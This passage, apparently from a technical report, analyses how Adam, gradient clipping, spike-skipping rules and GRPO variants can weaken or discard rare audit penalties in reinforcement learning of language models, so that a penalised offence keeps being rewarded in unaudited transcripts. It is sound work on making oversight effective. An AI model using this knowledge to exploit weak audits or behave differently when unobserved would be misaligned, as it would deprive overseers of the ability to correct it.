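| Adam without resets | 28.8% |
| Adam with full resets | 23.5% |

With PPO, Adam-Rel beat ordinary Adam on 33 of 55 Atari games. Full resets significantly harmed performance on Atari and also did far worse in the game Craftax. Ellis and colleagues conclude that the old averages contain useful information and that contamination from them can't explain why resets help.

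The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Ellis and colleagues tested full resets with DQN on the 12 games from the earlier work and roughly reproduced the scores Asadi and colleagues had reported for that agent. But ordinary Adam did much better in their tests than in the earlier work, so full resets no longer looked like an improvement. The groups also used different training lengths and settings. Asadi and colleagues reset the counter as well, which may explain part of the benefit they found.

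The interval between resets probably matters too. PPO commonly makes about 16 updates on each batch of data, so an optimizer that resets for every batch never builds up a useful average. In most of the experiments, the value-learning agents made hundreds of updates or more between resets. Huang and colleagues found that intervals much shorter than 500 updates harmed pretraining.

Adam-Rel would not solve slow recovery after a penalty spike, because it leaves the inflated v in place and multiplies the steps from penalties and ordinary gradients by the same factor. Resetting both moments would clear v, but most of a large spike's push comes through m in later updates. With β2 = 0.999, a reset immediately after the spike would cancel 90% of the push, while waiting 22 updates would preserve about 90% of it.

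Erasing the rest of the first moment, m, might do little harm in language-model training. Mukherjee and colleagues found a cosine similarity of −0.007 between m and the next gradient in reinforcement learning, compared with 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning. They interpret the near-zero value as a sign that the objective keeps changing, but random differences between batches could also produce it.

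Resetting v alone right after a spike would make the next update much larger, because the first moment would still contain the penalty at nearly its original strength but the large denominator would be gone. If Adam also restarted the bias correction for v, a spike of 1,000 would move the parameter by about 89 learning rates in the next update, and a spike of 10,000 by about 899. A more severe penalty would again produce a larger update, even if it came from a faulty score.

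## Whether rare penalties win over many steps

Clipping and Adam limit the effect of each penalty, but the effects of many penalties might still add up over a run. Under plain gradient descent, the parameters move away from the offence over time whenever the average gradient points that way. Under Adam, they can instead drift steadily towards the offence, and a longer run takes them further. The direction under Adam depends mainly on how the number of steps between penalties compares with how long Adam's running averages retain past gradients.

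### A problem that Adam gets wrong

In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) observed that, in practice, some rare batches of data produce large, informative gradients whose influence dies out quickly. They built a small problem with this feature, in which training adjusts a single parameter x, ranging from −1 to 1, to minimize a loss that changes from update to update. The loss is Cx on every third update, with C greater than 2, and −x on the other two.

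Over three updates, the slopes add up to C − 2, which is positive, so the best fixed value is x = −1. Plain gradient descent goes there, but Adam goes to x = +1, the worst value available. If x stands for the tendency to offend, the two updates with slope −1 reward the offence and the update with slope C punishes it.

The proof sets β1 to 0 and β2 to 1/(1 + C²). For C = 3, β2 is 0.1, and after a few cycles v repeats the same three values:

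| Slope | v | Adam's step, in learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 8.21 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 |

Each cycle moves x by +0.68 learning rates, whereas plain gradient descent would move it by −1. The large gradient makes up almost all of v when it arrives, so Adam divides 3 by nearly 3. By the next update, most of its contribution to v has decayed, and the small gradients get almost full steps. In this extreme case, Adam roughly counts updates in each direction instead of adding up gradients, so the two small gradients outweigh the large one. This remains true for a larger C. With C = 1,000 and β2 set by the same rule, the steps are −1.00, +0.71 and +1.00.

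No one trains with a β2 of 0.1, so Reddi and colleagues also proved a more general result. For any constant β1 and β2 with β1 < √β2, there is a problem on which Adam's average loss stays above that of the best fixed x, however long the run. Common settings meet this condition, since β1 is usually 0.9 and √0.95 is about 0.975. In the example used for the proof, the slope is C once every C updates and −1 otherwise, so the slopes add up to +1 per cycle. The proof needs C to be large enough for the large gradient's effect on v to fade by the middle of the cycle, so C must be nearly 500 for β2 = 0.95 and about 43,000 for β2 = 0.999. Adam can fail at a much smaller C, and with β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.95 it already moves the wrong way at C = 10.

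Two further theorems show that neither random order nor a larger ε, the constant in Adam's denominator, fixes the problem. If the slope is C with a probability slightly above 1/(C + 1) and −1 otherwise, Adam's expected step still points away from the best value once C is large enough. For any fixed ε, one can scale up the slopes until ε no longer matters.

They also ran a simulation that closely resembles a rare audit. The slope was 1,010 once every 101 updates and −10 on the other 100, with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99. The large slope slightly outweighs the other 100 combined, so x should decrease, but Adam took it to +1. The same happened when the large slope appeared at random with probability 1%.

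### Removing the condition on beta1 and beta2

After these results, it was still possible that Adam was safe when β1 was at least √β2, or that it failed only when gradients differed enormously in size. In July 2026, Heilman and Mohanty's *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* ruled out both possibilities. Their theorem covers every β1 and β2 from 0 up to but not including 1, and the gradients in their example always have a size between 1 and 3.

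The example again repeats every three updates, with slopes of 2 + δ, −1 and −1, where δ is a small positive number. The argument starts from δ = 0:

1. The three gradients cancel, and once the averages have settled into a cycle, the three values of m add up to zero as well.
2. The first moment m is positive only in the update with the large slope. In the other two it is negative.
3. The second moment v is largest in that same update, because it has just absorbed the largest square.
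4. Adam therefore divides the push towards −1 by a larger number than the pushes towards +1, and x drifts towards +1.
5. The drift changes continuously with δ, so it survives when the slope is slightly above 2 and the best value has become −1.

The conclusion also holds when the slope at each update is random, equal to 2 + δ with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. Heilman and Mohanty extend the periodic example to several relatives of Adam, including AdamW, which is common in language-model training and also shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero. For AdamW, they let x range from −4 to −2 so that this shrinkage pushes in the same direction as the drift. They reduce Muon to a single parameter, where it uses only the sign of m and so takes one step down and two steps up in every cycle.

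The theorem is less alarming in practice because δ may have to be tiny. When one update in three is penalized, Adam with β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.95 goes the wrong way only if the penalty's slope is between 2 and about 2.04. With β2 = 0.999, the range ends at about 2.0008. A trainer could avoid the problem by making the penalty slightly more severe. No choice of β1 and β2 makes Adam follow the average gradient on every problem, but frequent penalties fail only when they nearly balance the ordinary gradients, while rare penalties can fail even when they outweigh those gradients by a much wider margin.

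### How long the gap between penalties can be

Suppose one update in every N is a penalty with a gradient of −F, and every other update has a gradient of +1 towards the offence. For now, assume that there is no clipping, β1 is 0, ε is negligible, the penalties arrive at regular intervals, and v has settled into a repeating cycle.

1. In the update with the penalty, v jumps to a value V, and the parameter moves F/√V learning rates away from the offence.
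2. After j ordinary updates, v has decayed to about V·β2ʲ, so that update moves the parameter β2^(−j/2)/√V learning rates towards the offence.
3. Both movements contain √V, which cancels. The penalty wins if

F > β2^(−1/2) + β2^(−2/2) + … + β2^(−(N−1)/2)

Under plain gradient descent, each of the N − 1 terms on the right would be 1, and the penalty would win whenever F exceeds N − 1. Under Adam, v keeps shrinking after the penalty, so each term is larger than the one before, by 2.6% for β2 = 0.95 and 0.05% for β2 = 0.999.

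Adam's memory is roughly 1/(1 − β2) updates, which is 20 for β2 = 0.95 and 1,000 for β2 = 0.999. If the gap is much shorter than that, v hardly changes between penalties, all the terms stay close to 1, and the expected direction survives. If the gap is much longer, the terms grow exponentially, and so does the severity needed to outweigh them. Equivalently, the longest gap at which penalties still win grows only with the logarithm of F. The table also includes the small contribution of ordinary gradients to v, which the inequality leaves out:

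| Severity F | Longest winning gap, plain gradient descent | Adam, β2 = 0.95 | Adam, β2 = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 128 | 811 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 217 | 3,583 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 396 | 12,428 |

With β2 = 0.95, a large penalty that grows tenfold can come about 90 updates further apart and still win. A penalty of 1,000,000 can be only about three times as rare as a penalty of 1,000, while under plain gradient descent it could be a thousand times as rare. The simulation by Reddi and colleagues fits this pattern. Its large gradient was 101 times the ordinary one and came every 101 updates, which exceeds the limit of 82 updates that the same calculation gives for β2 = 0.99.

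Penalties can win at a gap of 128 because each one inflates v, which shrinks the 127 ordinary updates that follow. When β1 is 0, a single penalty moves the parameter by at most 4.47 learning rates, enough to outweigh only four ordinary updates at full size. But with v inflated, the 127 updates together also move the parameter by no more than 4.47 learning rates, about 3.5% of their normal speed. Near the limit, then, a rare penalty under Adam deters mostly through the general slowdown described earlier, which brings training almost to a halt.

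Changing the assumptions moves the limits by different amounts:

| Assumption changed, with β2 = 0.95 | Longest gap, F = 1,000 | Longest gap, F = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 128 | 396 |
| β1 = 0.9 | about 138 | about 406 |
| ordinary gradients of size 1 average only +0.1 towards the offence | about 225 | about 494 |
| penalties arrive at random | about 60 on average | about 130 on average |

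Momentum makes little difference. A weaker pull towards the offence helps more, though a penalty's effect still grows only with the logarithm of its severity. Random timing does the most damage, and it is also the realistic case, since audits are meant to be unpredictable. Some gaps between penalties then last several times the average by chance. During these long gaps, v decays completely, ordinary updates regain their full size, and the model moves further towards the offence than the penalties that follow short gaps can undo.

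As with clipping, the offence then grows until penalties are frequent enough to balance the pull. Suppose the pull stays at +1 and penalties of 1,000 arrive at random. Plain gradient descent would balance at about one penalty per 1,000 updates, and Adam with β2 = 0.95 at about one per 60. At the same audit rate, Adam would therefore leave the offence roughly 17 times as common as plain gradient descent would. With penalties of 1,000,000, the offence would be more than 7,000 times as common.

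The analysis so far leaves out norm clipping, which caps F at the threshold. With a threshold of five times the ordinary gradient, the longest gap in this model falls to five updates.

### Matching beta2 to the problem

In *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) pointed out that Reddi and colleagues fixed β1 and β2 before constructing a problem that defeats them, whereas practitioners can choose β1 and β2 to suit a problem they already have. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed problem, Adam approaches a solution if β2 is close enough to 1 and β1 is below √β2. If β2 is too small, Adam can diverge.

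The longer version, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, gives the condition in more detail. If the training data consists of n batches, it is enough that

β2 ≥ 1 − O((1 − β1ⁿ)/n⁵)

where O(…) hides a constant that depends on the problem. The fifth power is not meant to be tight, so the formula can't supply a setting for a real run. The direction of the advice is clear, however: the smaller the batches, and so the more of them, the closer β2 should be to 1. In one experiment they cite, on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the best β2 was 0.999 at a batch size of 64 and 0.95 at 2,048 or more.

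Heilman and Mohanty found gaps in this work's proof of divergence, for instance that the functions in its example are mostly discontinuous. They think the gaps can be fixed, and their objections don't concern the convergence results.

For rare penalties this is the strongest of the replies, because the inequality above supports it. The smallest severity that wins falls quickly as β2 rises:

| β2 | Memory, in updates | Severity needed, one penalty per 200 updates | Severity needed, one per 2,000 |
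|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | about 6,450 | about 7 × 10²³ |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 340 | about 4.6 million |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 210 | about 3,400 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | about 200 | about 2,100 |
| plain gradient descent | – | 199 | 1,999 |

A trainer who knows the gap can therefore restore most of the effect of severity by choosing a β2 that gives a memory several times as long as the gap. But if auditing succeeds and the model offends a tenth as often, the gap grows from 200 updates to 2,000. With β2 = 0.999, a penalty of 300 would have been ample at the start but would by then be far too small. The trainer would have to choose β2 for the lowest offence rate that the penalties are meant to reach, and accept that a longer memory slows recovery from spikes.

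The convergence theorem also becomes weaker as penalties become more severe. If individual batches still have nonzero gradients where the average gradient is zero, the theorem guarantees only that Adam gets near such a point. The remaining error term in the bound shrinks as β2 approaches 1 but grows with the size of those individual gradients. If the penalty's gradient stays at size F at that point, this term grows at least in proportion to F.

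Finally, the theorems describe long-run behavior, but reinforcement learning on language models may stop after a few hundred updates. If a penalty occurs once per 2,000 updates on average, a run of 270 updates has an 87% chance of containing none. In such a run, the penalty cannot affect training, whether the optimizer is plain gradient descent or Adam with any value of β2.

### Constructed examples and practical success

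Another reply is that the counterexamples are artificial. Reddi and colleagues agree that they constructed theirs carefully, but argue that similar situations could at least slow training in practice. The objection is reasonable for ordinary training, because most batches contain some evidence about most of what the model should learn. The common gradients and the rare large ones therefore usually point in the same direction, and it matters little if Adam gives the large ones too little weight.

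An audit scheme removes that protection. Training rewards the offence in unaudited transcripts and punishes it in audited ones, so the common and rare gradients point in opposing directions by design. Reddi and colleagues had to build this conflict into their example by hand. Their example is still artificial in that its slopes never change, while in a real model both the pull toward the offence and the penalties change as the model learns.

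GPT-3 and the Llama and DeepSeek models all trained well with Adam at a β1 of 0.9 and a β2 of 0.95, although the theorem of Reddi and colleagues applies to those values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested 2,500 combinations of β1 and β2 on two standard image-recognition datasets. The training loss was low for almost any β1 as long as β2 was large, and where both were small it was only about 1.4 times as high. The difference was much larger on a constructed problem like the counterexample of Reddi and colleagues, where the error in the bad region was 70 times as high.

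But this record comes from tasks where failures show up in the loss. If Adam's updates mostly follow the common gradients and a rare penalty has little effect, the average reward on unaudited transcripts still looks good, and may even be higher than if the penalty had worked as a deterrent. A high average reward is therefore little evidence that the penalties had their intended effect.

### AMSGrad and ADOPT

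Reddi and colleagues proposed a repair called AMSGrad. It computes v as Adam does, but divides by the square root of the largest v it has seen so far:

v̂ ← max(v̂, v)

The denominator then never shrinks between penalties, which removes the cause of the drift. Reddi and colleagues proved that, for convex losses with bounded gradients and parameters, the average excess loss over the best fixed parameters falls towards zero at a rate of about 1/√T after T updates. Their proof needed β1 to decrease during training, but Heilman and Mohanty cite later work that removes this requirement when β1 < √β2. In the simulation with slopes of 1,010 and −10, AMSGrad reached the correct value. It also did somewhat better than Adam on two small image-recognition tasks.

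In the audit model, AMSGrad restores the full effect of severity. After the first penalty of 1,000, with β2 = 0.95, the denominator stays at about 224. Each later penalty then moves the parameter by 4.47 times the learning rate, and each ordinary update moves it by 0.0045 times the learning rate. Over a gap of 200 updates, the ordinary updates add up to 0.89, well below the penalty's 4.47. Penalties outweigh the ordinary updates up to a gap of 1,000, as under plain gradient descent.

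However, ordinary learning through that parameter then becomes 224 times slower for the rest of the run, whereas Adam would recover. A penalty of 1,000,000 would slow it by a factor of 224,000, and so would a single faulty score of that size. The trainer could raise the learning rate to compensate, but each penalty would then cause a step as large as under plain gradient descent. The guarantee also weakens, because the bound on the average excess loss is proportional to the largest gradient. Ignoring constants, that bound falls below the size of an ordinary gradient only after about F² updates, or a million for F = 1,000.

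This permanent slowdown is a plausible reason why AMSGrad is little used. Heilman and Mohanty remark that Adam still appears more popular, but don't explain why. Adam also works well on ordinary tasks, so most practitioners have little need for a fix.

AMSGrad can also fail on non-convex problems. In *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) studied a one-parameter loss that curves upwards on half of the updates and slightly more strongly downwards on the other half. The average loss has a local maximum at w = 0, which training should leave. They proved that AMSGrad without momentum can settle there. In their simulations it did so with momentum as well, while Adam with momentum avoided the maximum but didn't reach a minimum either. They describe their examples as toys far from practice. Still, the result shows that AMSGrad's guarantee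 for convex problems can't be assumed to hold for neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

ADOPT (Taniguchi et al., 2024) gives older gradients less weight in v, as Adam does, but changes the order of the operations. It divides the current gradient by the √v of the previous update, adds the result to m, and only then updates v. If gradients in different updates are independent, the denominator is independent of the gradient it divides, so the average step has the same sign as the average gradient. A large penalty no longer shrinks its own step by increasing the denominator. Taniguchi and colleagues proved that ADOPT converges for any β2, so β2 doesn't have to be matched to the problem.

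ADOPT achieves this by giving up Adam's limit on step size. If β1 is 0, a penalty of 1,000 after a long series of ordinary gradients of size 1 moves the parameter by 1,000 times the learning rate, and a faulty score of that size moves it just as far. The developers later added a clip on the normalized gradient for stability. Its threshold is the fourth root of the number of updates, which is about 4 at update 270 and 10 at update 10,000. In an endless run, the threshold grows without limit, so a penalty of any given size eventually passes unclipped. In a run of a few hundred updates, the clip cuts penalties of 10 and 1,000,000 to the same size.

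## Spike handling in large runs: when the penalty is thrown away

Clipping and Adam weaken a huge penalty, but part of it still reaches the parameters. Many large training runs also have rules that discard an abnormal update or return the run to an earlier point. In the earlier example, ordinary updates have a gradient of +1 and one update in 100 contains a penalty of 200. The mean gradient was −1.01 without clipping and +0.94 with a clipping threshold of 5. If a rule skips every update that contains a penalty, the mean is +0.99 and the penalties do nothing to deter the offence.

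### Rewinding the run

The loss spiked about 20 times when Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, in 2022. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team responded to each spike by going back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and optimizer, and skipping several hundred batches of data. According to *COPUS* (2026), the checkpoint came from about 100 updates before the spike.

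The PaLM team also found that replaying the batch that had set off a spike did not reliably cause another one. They suspected that a spike needs a rare combination of a particular batch and a particular optimizer state. The optimizer can contribute, for example, when its second moment decays, which Bai and colleagues observed before loss spikes.

Later experiments suggest that the data is often not the main cause. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes a test that skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the average of the last 1,000 updates, and restored the optimizer's previous state. This delayed the spikes but did not prevent them. Marin, an open project that trained a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, tried clipping more tightly and skipping updates with unusual losses or gradients, but neither made much difference. The spikes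 ended when the team changed the architecture to normalize two quantities that the model's attention layers compare.

With a deliberate penalty, the score itself causes the spike, so replaying the penalized transcript from a nearby checkpoint with the same score would produce a huge gradient again. Rewinding restores the parameters and Adam's averages from before the penalty, which would erase all of its effects. Any penalties in the skipped batches would be lost too. At one penalty per 100 updates, skipping 300 batches would remove about three more.

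More recent teams don't rewind for every spike. *K2-V2* (2025), which trained a model with 70 billion parameters, ignored narrow spikes, from which training recovers by itself. After wide spikes, it automatically returned to the last checkpoint, because they sometimes harmed the model's performance on later tasks. Clipping and Adam limit how far a single penalty can move the model, so the penalty would probably cause a narrow spike at most, and a rule like this might well ignore it.

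Teams still plan for rewinding. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes saving a checkpoint about every 250 updates to make rewinding convenient, and using a monitor that restarted or rewound training when the loss behaved abnormally. Loss spikes led to rollbacks during pretraining of the team's largest model, which has 375 billion parameters.

### Skipping single updates

Catching an abnormal gradient before the optimizer uses it takes less compute than dealing with it afterward. OLMo-core, the Allen Institute for AI's software for pretraining its OLMo models, includes a "skip-step optimizer" for this purpose.

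By default, OLMo-core's skip-step optimizer compares each update's loss and gradient norm with those of the previous 128 updates, and skips the update if either value is more than six standard deviations above its average (*Source code for olmo_core.optim.skip_step_optimizer*). If ordinary gradient norms average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is 2.2, so an isolated penalty that produces a norm of 3 or 3,000 has no effect.

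The norms of skipped updates still count towards the average and standard deviation, so a discarded penalty raises the limit for later ones. After one spike with a norm of 1,000, the average is 8.8 and the standard deviation is 88, so the limit is about 540. For the next 128 updates, the rule would skip another penalty with a norm of 1,000 but allow one with a norm of 500.

Suppose that m of the last 128 updates contained penalties of the same very large size F. The average norm is then about mF/128 and the standard deviation is about

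F · √[m(128 − m)/(128 · 127)]

Both are proportional to F, as is the norm of the next penalty, so F cancels. The next penalty passes only if m is at least 4. If penalties arrive at regular intervals, the rule therefore allows all but the first four when the gap is at most 32 updates, and discards all of them when the gap is longer.

The rule for Baichuan-M1, a medical language model, is much stricter. As *Baichuan-M1* (2025) explains, the developers skipped an update early in pretraining if its gradient norm exceeded

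1.2 × (average of the last 100 recorded norms) + 0.1

With an average norm of 1, the limit is 1.3. The rule never skips two updates in a row, so the optimizer uses the gradient after a skipped update even if its norm is also above the limit.

The developers reasoned that a large gradient can come from unusual data or from the parameters reaching a steep region, and they wanted to remove only the effect of unusual data. The limit on consecutive skips fits this aim because, in a steep region, the next batch will probably produce a large gradient too, and training needs to respond to it.

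A penalty from a random audit looks like unusual data, because the next batch is usually normal. A penalty only gets through if the previous update was skipped. If a fraction p of updates contain a severe penalty, at random, the fraction of penalties that get through is p/(1 + p). The table compares this with the OLMo rule, assuming that all penalties are equally large and far above the limits, and that the loss stays normal:

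| Penalty rate p | Penalties that pass the OLMo rule | Penalties that pass the Baichuan-M1 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 5% | 89% | 5% |
| 20% | nearly all | 17% |

At a penalty rate of 1%, the Baichuan-M1 rule would let through only about one penalty per 10,000 updates, and clipping and Adam would still shrink the effect of each one. Larger penalties would not change either column.

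OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, used a fixed limit instead. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe the rule in *OPEN-1B*: the software clipped gradients to a norm of 1 and skipped five updates whenever the norm before clipping exceeded 5. Their records show how rarely either step was needed:

| Event | Count in 80,957 updates |
|---|---|
| Norm above 1, so clipping took effect | 343 |
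| Norm above 2 | 89 |
| Batches that triggered the skip rule | 2 |
| Updates skipped | 10 |

The two batches had norms of 5.78 and 6.88. The largest norm of the run, 7.06, did not trigger the rule, perhaps because it occurred during the first few hundred updates, while the learning rate was still rising.

The median gradient norm was 0.129, so clipping began at about 8 times the median and skipping at about 39 times. A penalty with a spike ratio of 38 would therefore have had the same effect as one with a ratio of 8. At a ratio of 40, the penalty would have had no effect, and the run would also have lost several ordinary updates. If such a penalty occurred once every 200 updates, the rule would discard 2.5% of the training run, compared with the 0.01% that Donaghy and colleagues lost.

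*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that when the loss spiked during the training of Ling, a model with about 300 billion parameters, the software skipped the update and mixed its data into later batches at random. If the spike persisted, the software lowered the learning rate for that update. Reusing the data makes sense if a spike comes from an unlucky combination of batch and optimizer state, since the same data will probably be harmless later. But a transcript with a deliberate penalty could trigger this rule every time it returned.

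### ZClip: when a harsher penalty has less effect

Adaptive clipping keeps every update but changes the threshold during training. AutoClip, an early method, sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of all earlier gradient norms. With the 95th percentile, penalties that occur in fewer than 5% of updates can't raise the threshold much, however severe they are.

ZClip reacts to recent norms instead. It keeps running averages of the norm's mean μ and variance σ², in which each new value has a weight of 3%. For a gradient of norm g, it does the following:

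1. It computes how many standard deviations the norm is above the mean, z = (g − μ)/σ.
2. If z is at most 2.5, it leaves the gradient unchanged.
3. If z is larger, it shortens the gradient to the length μ + (2.5²/z) · σ.
4. It updates the running averages with the shortened length, so that the spike doesn't raise later thresholds.

The third step divides by z, so a larger spike ends up with a smaller norm. If gradient norms have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a norm of 1.5 is exactly at the threshold and stays at 1.5. A norm of 2 has a z of 5 and shrinks to 1.25. A norm of 10 has a z of 45 and shrinks to 1.03. As the penalty grows, the clipped norm approaches 1, the norm of an ordinary gradient.

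With fixed-threshold clipping, extra severity is merely wasted. Under ZClip, it makes the penalty weaker. The next table shows how much of an isolated spike each rule leaves, as a multiple of the ordinary gradient. The OPEN-1B column includes that run's clipping, while the others show the effect of the rule alone:

| Norm of the spike | ZClip | OLMo rule | Baichuan-M1 rule | OPEN-1B rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
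| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under all four rules, a fairly mild penalty has the most effect, and penalties above some size have less effect or none. If Adam follows ZClip, a penalty of 1,000 pushes the parameter back by about one learning rate in total, the length of one ordinary step.

More frequent penalties don't solve this problem. Under the OLMo rule, repeated penalties eventually count as normal because the rule records their full norms. ZClip records only the clipped norms, so it would keep treating severe penalties as outliers even if they occurred in a large share of updates. If training uses plain gradient descent and the ordinary gradient pulls fully towards the offence, severe penalties would have to occur in about half of all updates to cancel that pull under ZClip,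 compared with one in six under a fixed threshold of 5.

For pretraining, the method worked well. Kumar and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and compared several kinds of clipping at a learning rate of 0.001. HellaSwag is a test in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text:

| Clipping | Loss spikes | Test loss | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
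| none | 12 | 2.90 | 31.0% |
| fixed threshold of 1 | 6 | 2.33 | 43.0% |
| AutoClip | 0 | 2.20 | 48.1% |
| ZClip, spikes cut to the threshold | 1 | 2.19 | 48.0% |
| ZClip, spikes cut to the mean | 0 | 2.18 | 48.9% |
| ZClip, larger spikes cut more | 0 | 2.18 | 49.3% |

The three versions of ZClip differ little in their results, which only weakly support cutting larger spikes more. ZClip's advantage over a fixed threshold is much clearer at this learning rate. ZClip also worked at a learning rate of 0.003, where training with a fixed threshold failed. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the two methods reached the same training loss.

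### Why discarding spikes suits pretraining

A pretraining run processes billions of documents, many of which contain similar information, so if a rule discards ten updates out of 80,957, the model loses almost nothing that it can't learn from other batches. But a bad spike can waste a lot of time and energy. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier model with 65 billion parameters whose developers used an additional 30 days of training and 129 megawatt-hours of energy to deal with loss spikes.

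The data that causes a spike is also often of little value. To prevent spikes, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues removed documents that repeated the same short sequence 32 or more times (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). Donaghy and colleagues suspect that batches with few distinct tokens, or some other anomaly, caused the isolated large gradients in their run.

Huang and colleagues, who developed the SPAM optimizer, tested whether spikes do harm. They trained a model with 60 million parameters and set individual gradient entries to zero whenever they were far larger than their average. This improved the final perplexity.

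SPAM shrinks spiked gradient entries instead of deleting them, which preserves the information about which way each parameter should move. Lowering SPAM's limit improved performance at first but then made it worse, which the paper attributes to interference with the true gradient.

SPAM's trimming would weaken a deliberate penalty only slightly, because the trimming limit is loose enough that Adam's own normalization weakens it more. Apart from the effect of SPAM's regular resets, a gradient entry at the limit, about 71 times √v, still produces about nine-tenths of the largest total push that Adam allows with β2 = 0.999.

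ZClip cuts larger spikes more strongly. Kumar and colleagues explain this by treating a very high gradient norm as a sign of noise, while a gradient with a slightly raised norm probably still contains useful information. This is plausible for web text, but when a trainer makes a penalty a thousand times larger to show that an offence is serious, the extra size counts, by the same reasoning, as evidence that the update is mostly noise.

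Discarding a single update can lose a lot, because that update may be the only one in hundreds that contains any evidence against the offence. As with Adam, the average reward on unaudited transcripts would not reveal the loss.

Still, the gradient norm alone doesn't show whether a spike comes from a correct penalty or a faulty score. Kulkarni and colleagues observed failures in which rounding errors produced norms of up to 10¹¹, which is a good reason to have some protection in reinforcement learning too. Unlike clipping, skipping an update prevents a faulty gradient from moving the model at all, and it keeps the spike out of v if the software leaves Adam's averages unchanged.

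### Which rules apply in reinforcement learning

All the skip rules described here come from pretraining. Kumar and colleagues tested ZClip only in pretraining and name reinforcement learning as future work. Baichuan-M1's developers used their rule early in pretraining and don't mention it when they describe reinforcement learning. Walsh and colleagues list OLMo-core, which contains the skip-step optimizer, as pretraining code and list a separate library for later training.

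This is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning runs lack such rules, because a team may reuse its optimizer and monitoring software in later stages without mentioning it. Fixed-threshold norm clipping is common in reinforcement learning, and CAPO, described earlier, drops individual tokens whose estimated effect is too large. Anyone who relies on rare penalties should therefore check the training code for skip rules.

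If a team did carry over a pretraining rule, its effect would depend on what triggers it. With GRPO or Dr. GRPO, the advantages in each group add up to zero, and at the first update on a batch every probability ratio equals 1. If all outputs have equal weight, the loss is then zero with or without a penalty, so a rule that monitors only the loss would miss a spike that a gradient-norm rule would catch. Full group normalization removes a single penalty's severity, leaving it too small to trigger either kind of rule.

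Some reinforcement learning methods deliberately drop negative gradients, regardless of their size. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, trained models to answer questions about long documents. Because right and wrong answers drew on the same text, their wording overlapped heavily, and a wrong answer often contained many correct steps. Penalizing the whole answer also penalized those steps, and training became unstable.

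The team found that the largest gradients in wrong answers came from tokens with high entropy, where the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens. The rank correlation between entropy and gradient norm was 0.96. They therefore tried removing the gradients of some tokens, or of whole answers, when the advantage was negative. Average scores over six long-document benchmarks, for a model with 4 billion parameters, were:

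| Negative gradients removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| none (standard GRPO) | 56.07 |
| low-entropy tokens | 55.56 |
| high-entropy tokens | 57.02 |
| low-entropy answers, after 30 training steps | 56.66 |
| low-entropy answers, after 40 training steps | 55.47 |
| high-entropy answers | 57.36 |
| all, but only while entropy is too high (AEPO) | 59.36 |

Removing the negative gradients of uncertain answers raised the average by 1.3 points. Removing those of confident tokens lowered it by half a point, with a 4.6-point drop on a benchmark that tests finding specific items in long conversations. The team concluded that training should punish confident mistakes. They also warned that removing too many negative gradients can make the model's outputs too uniform, so that it stops exploring and its performance declines. The version that removed low-entropy answers lost more than a point between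 steps 30 and 40.

When the average entropy of a batch rises above an upper limit, AEPO, their final method, ignores every output with a negative advantage until entropy falls below a lower limit. AEPO gave the best result in the table, 3.3 points above standard GRPO. The team also used it for their main 30-billion-parameter model and reports that it kept longer training runs stable.

These gains came from dropping penalties for ordinary wrong answers, many of which were partly right, so they don't show that dropping a correct penalty for a serious offence is harmless. Under AEPO, a penalty of any size has no direct effect when entropy is too high. Removing only high-entropy answers would keep the penalties for confident offences, but it could discard penalties given while the model is still uncertain, which may be the easiest time to prevent an offence from becoming a habit.

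Combining AEPO with Dr. GRPO could also turn a severe penalty into noise. In the earlier group of eight, a penalty of 1,000 gives the offending output an advantage of −875 and each of the other seven +125. If AEPO removes the −875, the seven large positive advantages remain and push the model towards whatever those outputs contain, including offences that no auditor checked. Because the model sampled these outputs from its own distribution, equal pushes towards them cancel on average. The update can therefore be very large without deterring the offence, and a larger penalty would only increase the noise.

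## Measuring the loss in a run and choosing a remedy

The average reward doesn't show whether rare penalties work, so a trainer needs to record how clipping and Adam changed each penalty's effect on the parameters, and separately measure how often the model produces the penalized behavior.

### What to log

Training software usually plots averages over all updates, and one penalized update in 200 is invisible in such a plot. A trainer should record each penalized update individually, along with some ordinary updates for comparison:

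| What to record | Sign of a loss |
|---|---|
| Advantage of the penalized output after normalization | It stays near one value, such as −2.47 in groups of eight, for any F |
| Global gradient norm before and after clipping | The first number grows with F, while the second always equals the threshold |
| Parameter step actually taken | It is no longer than an ordinary step, although the clipped gradient is longer than an ordinary one |
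| Second moment v before and after | It jumps, and ordinary steps then stay small for many updates |
| Whether the software skipped the update | The parameters don't change |
| Log-probability of the penalized transcript | It hardly falls, or it falls and soon recovers |

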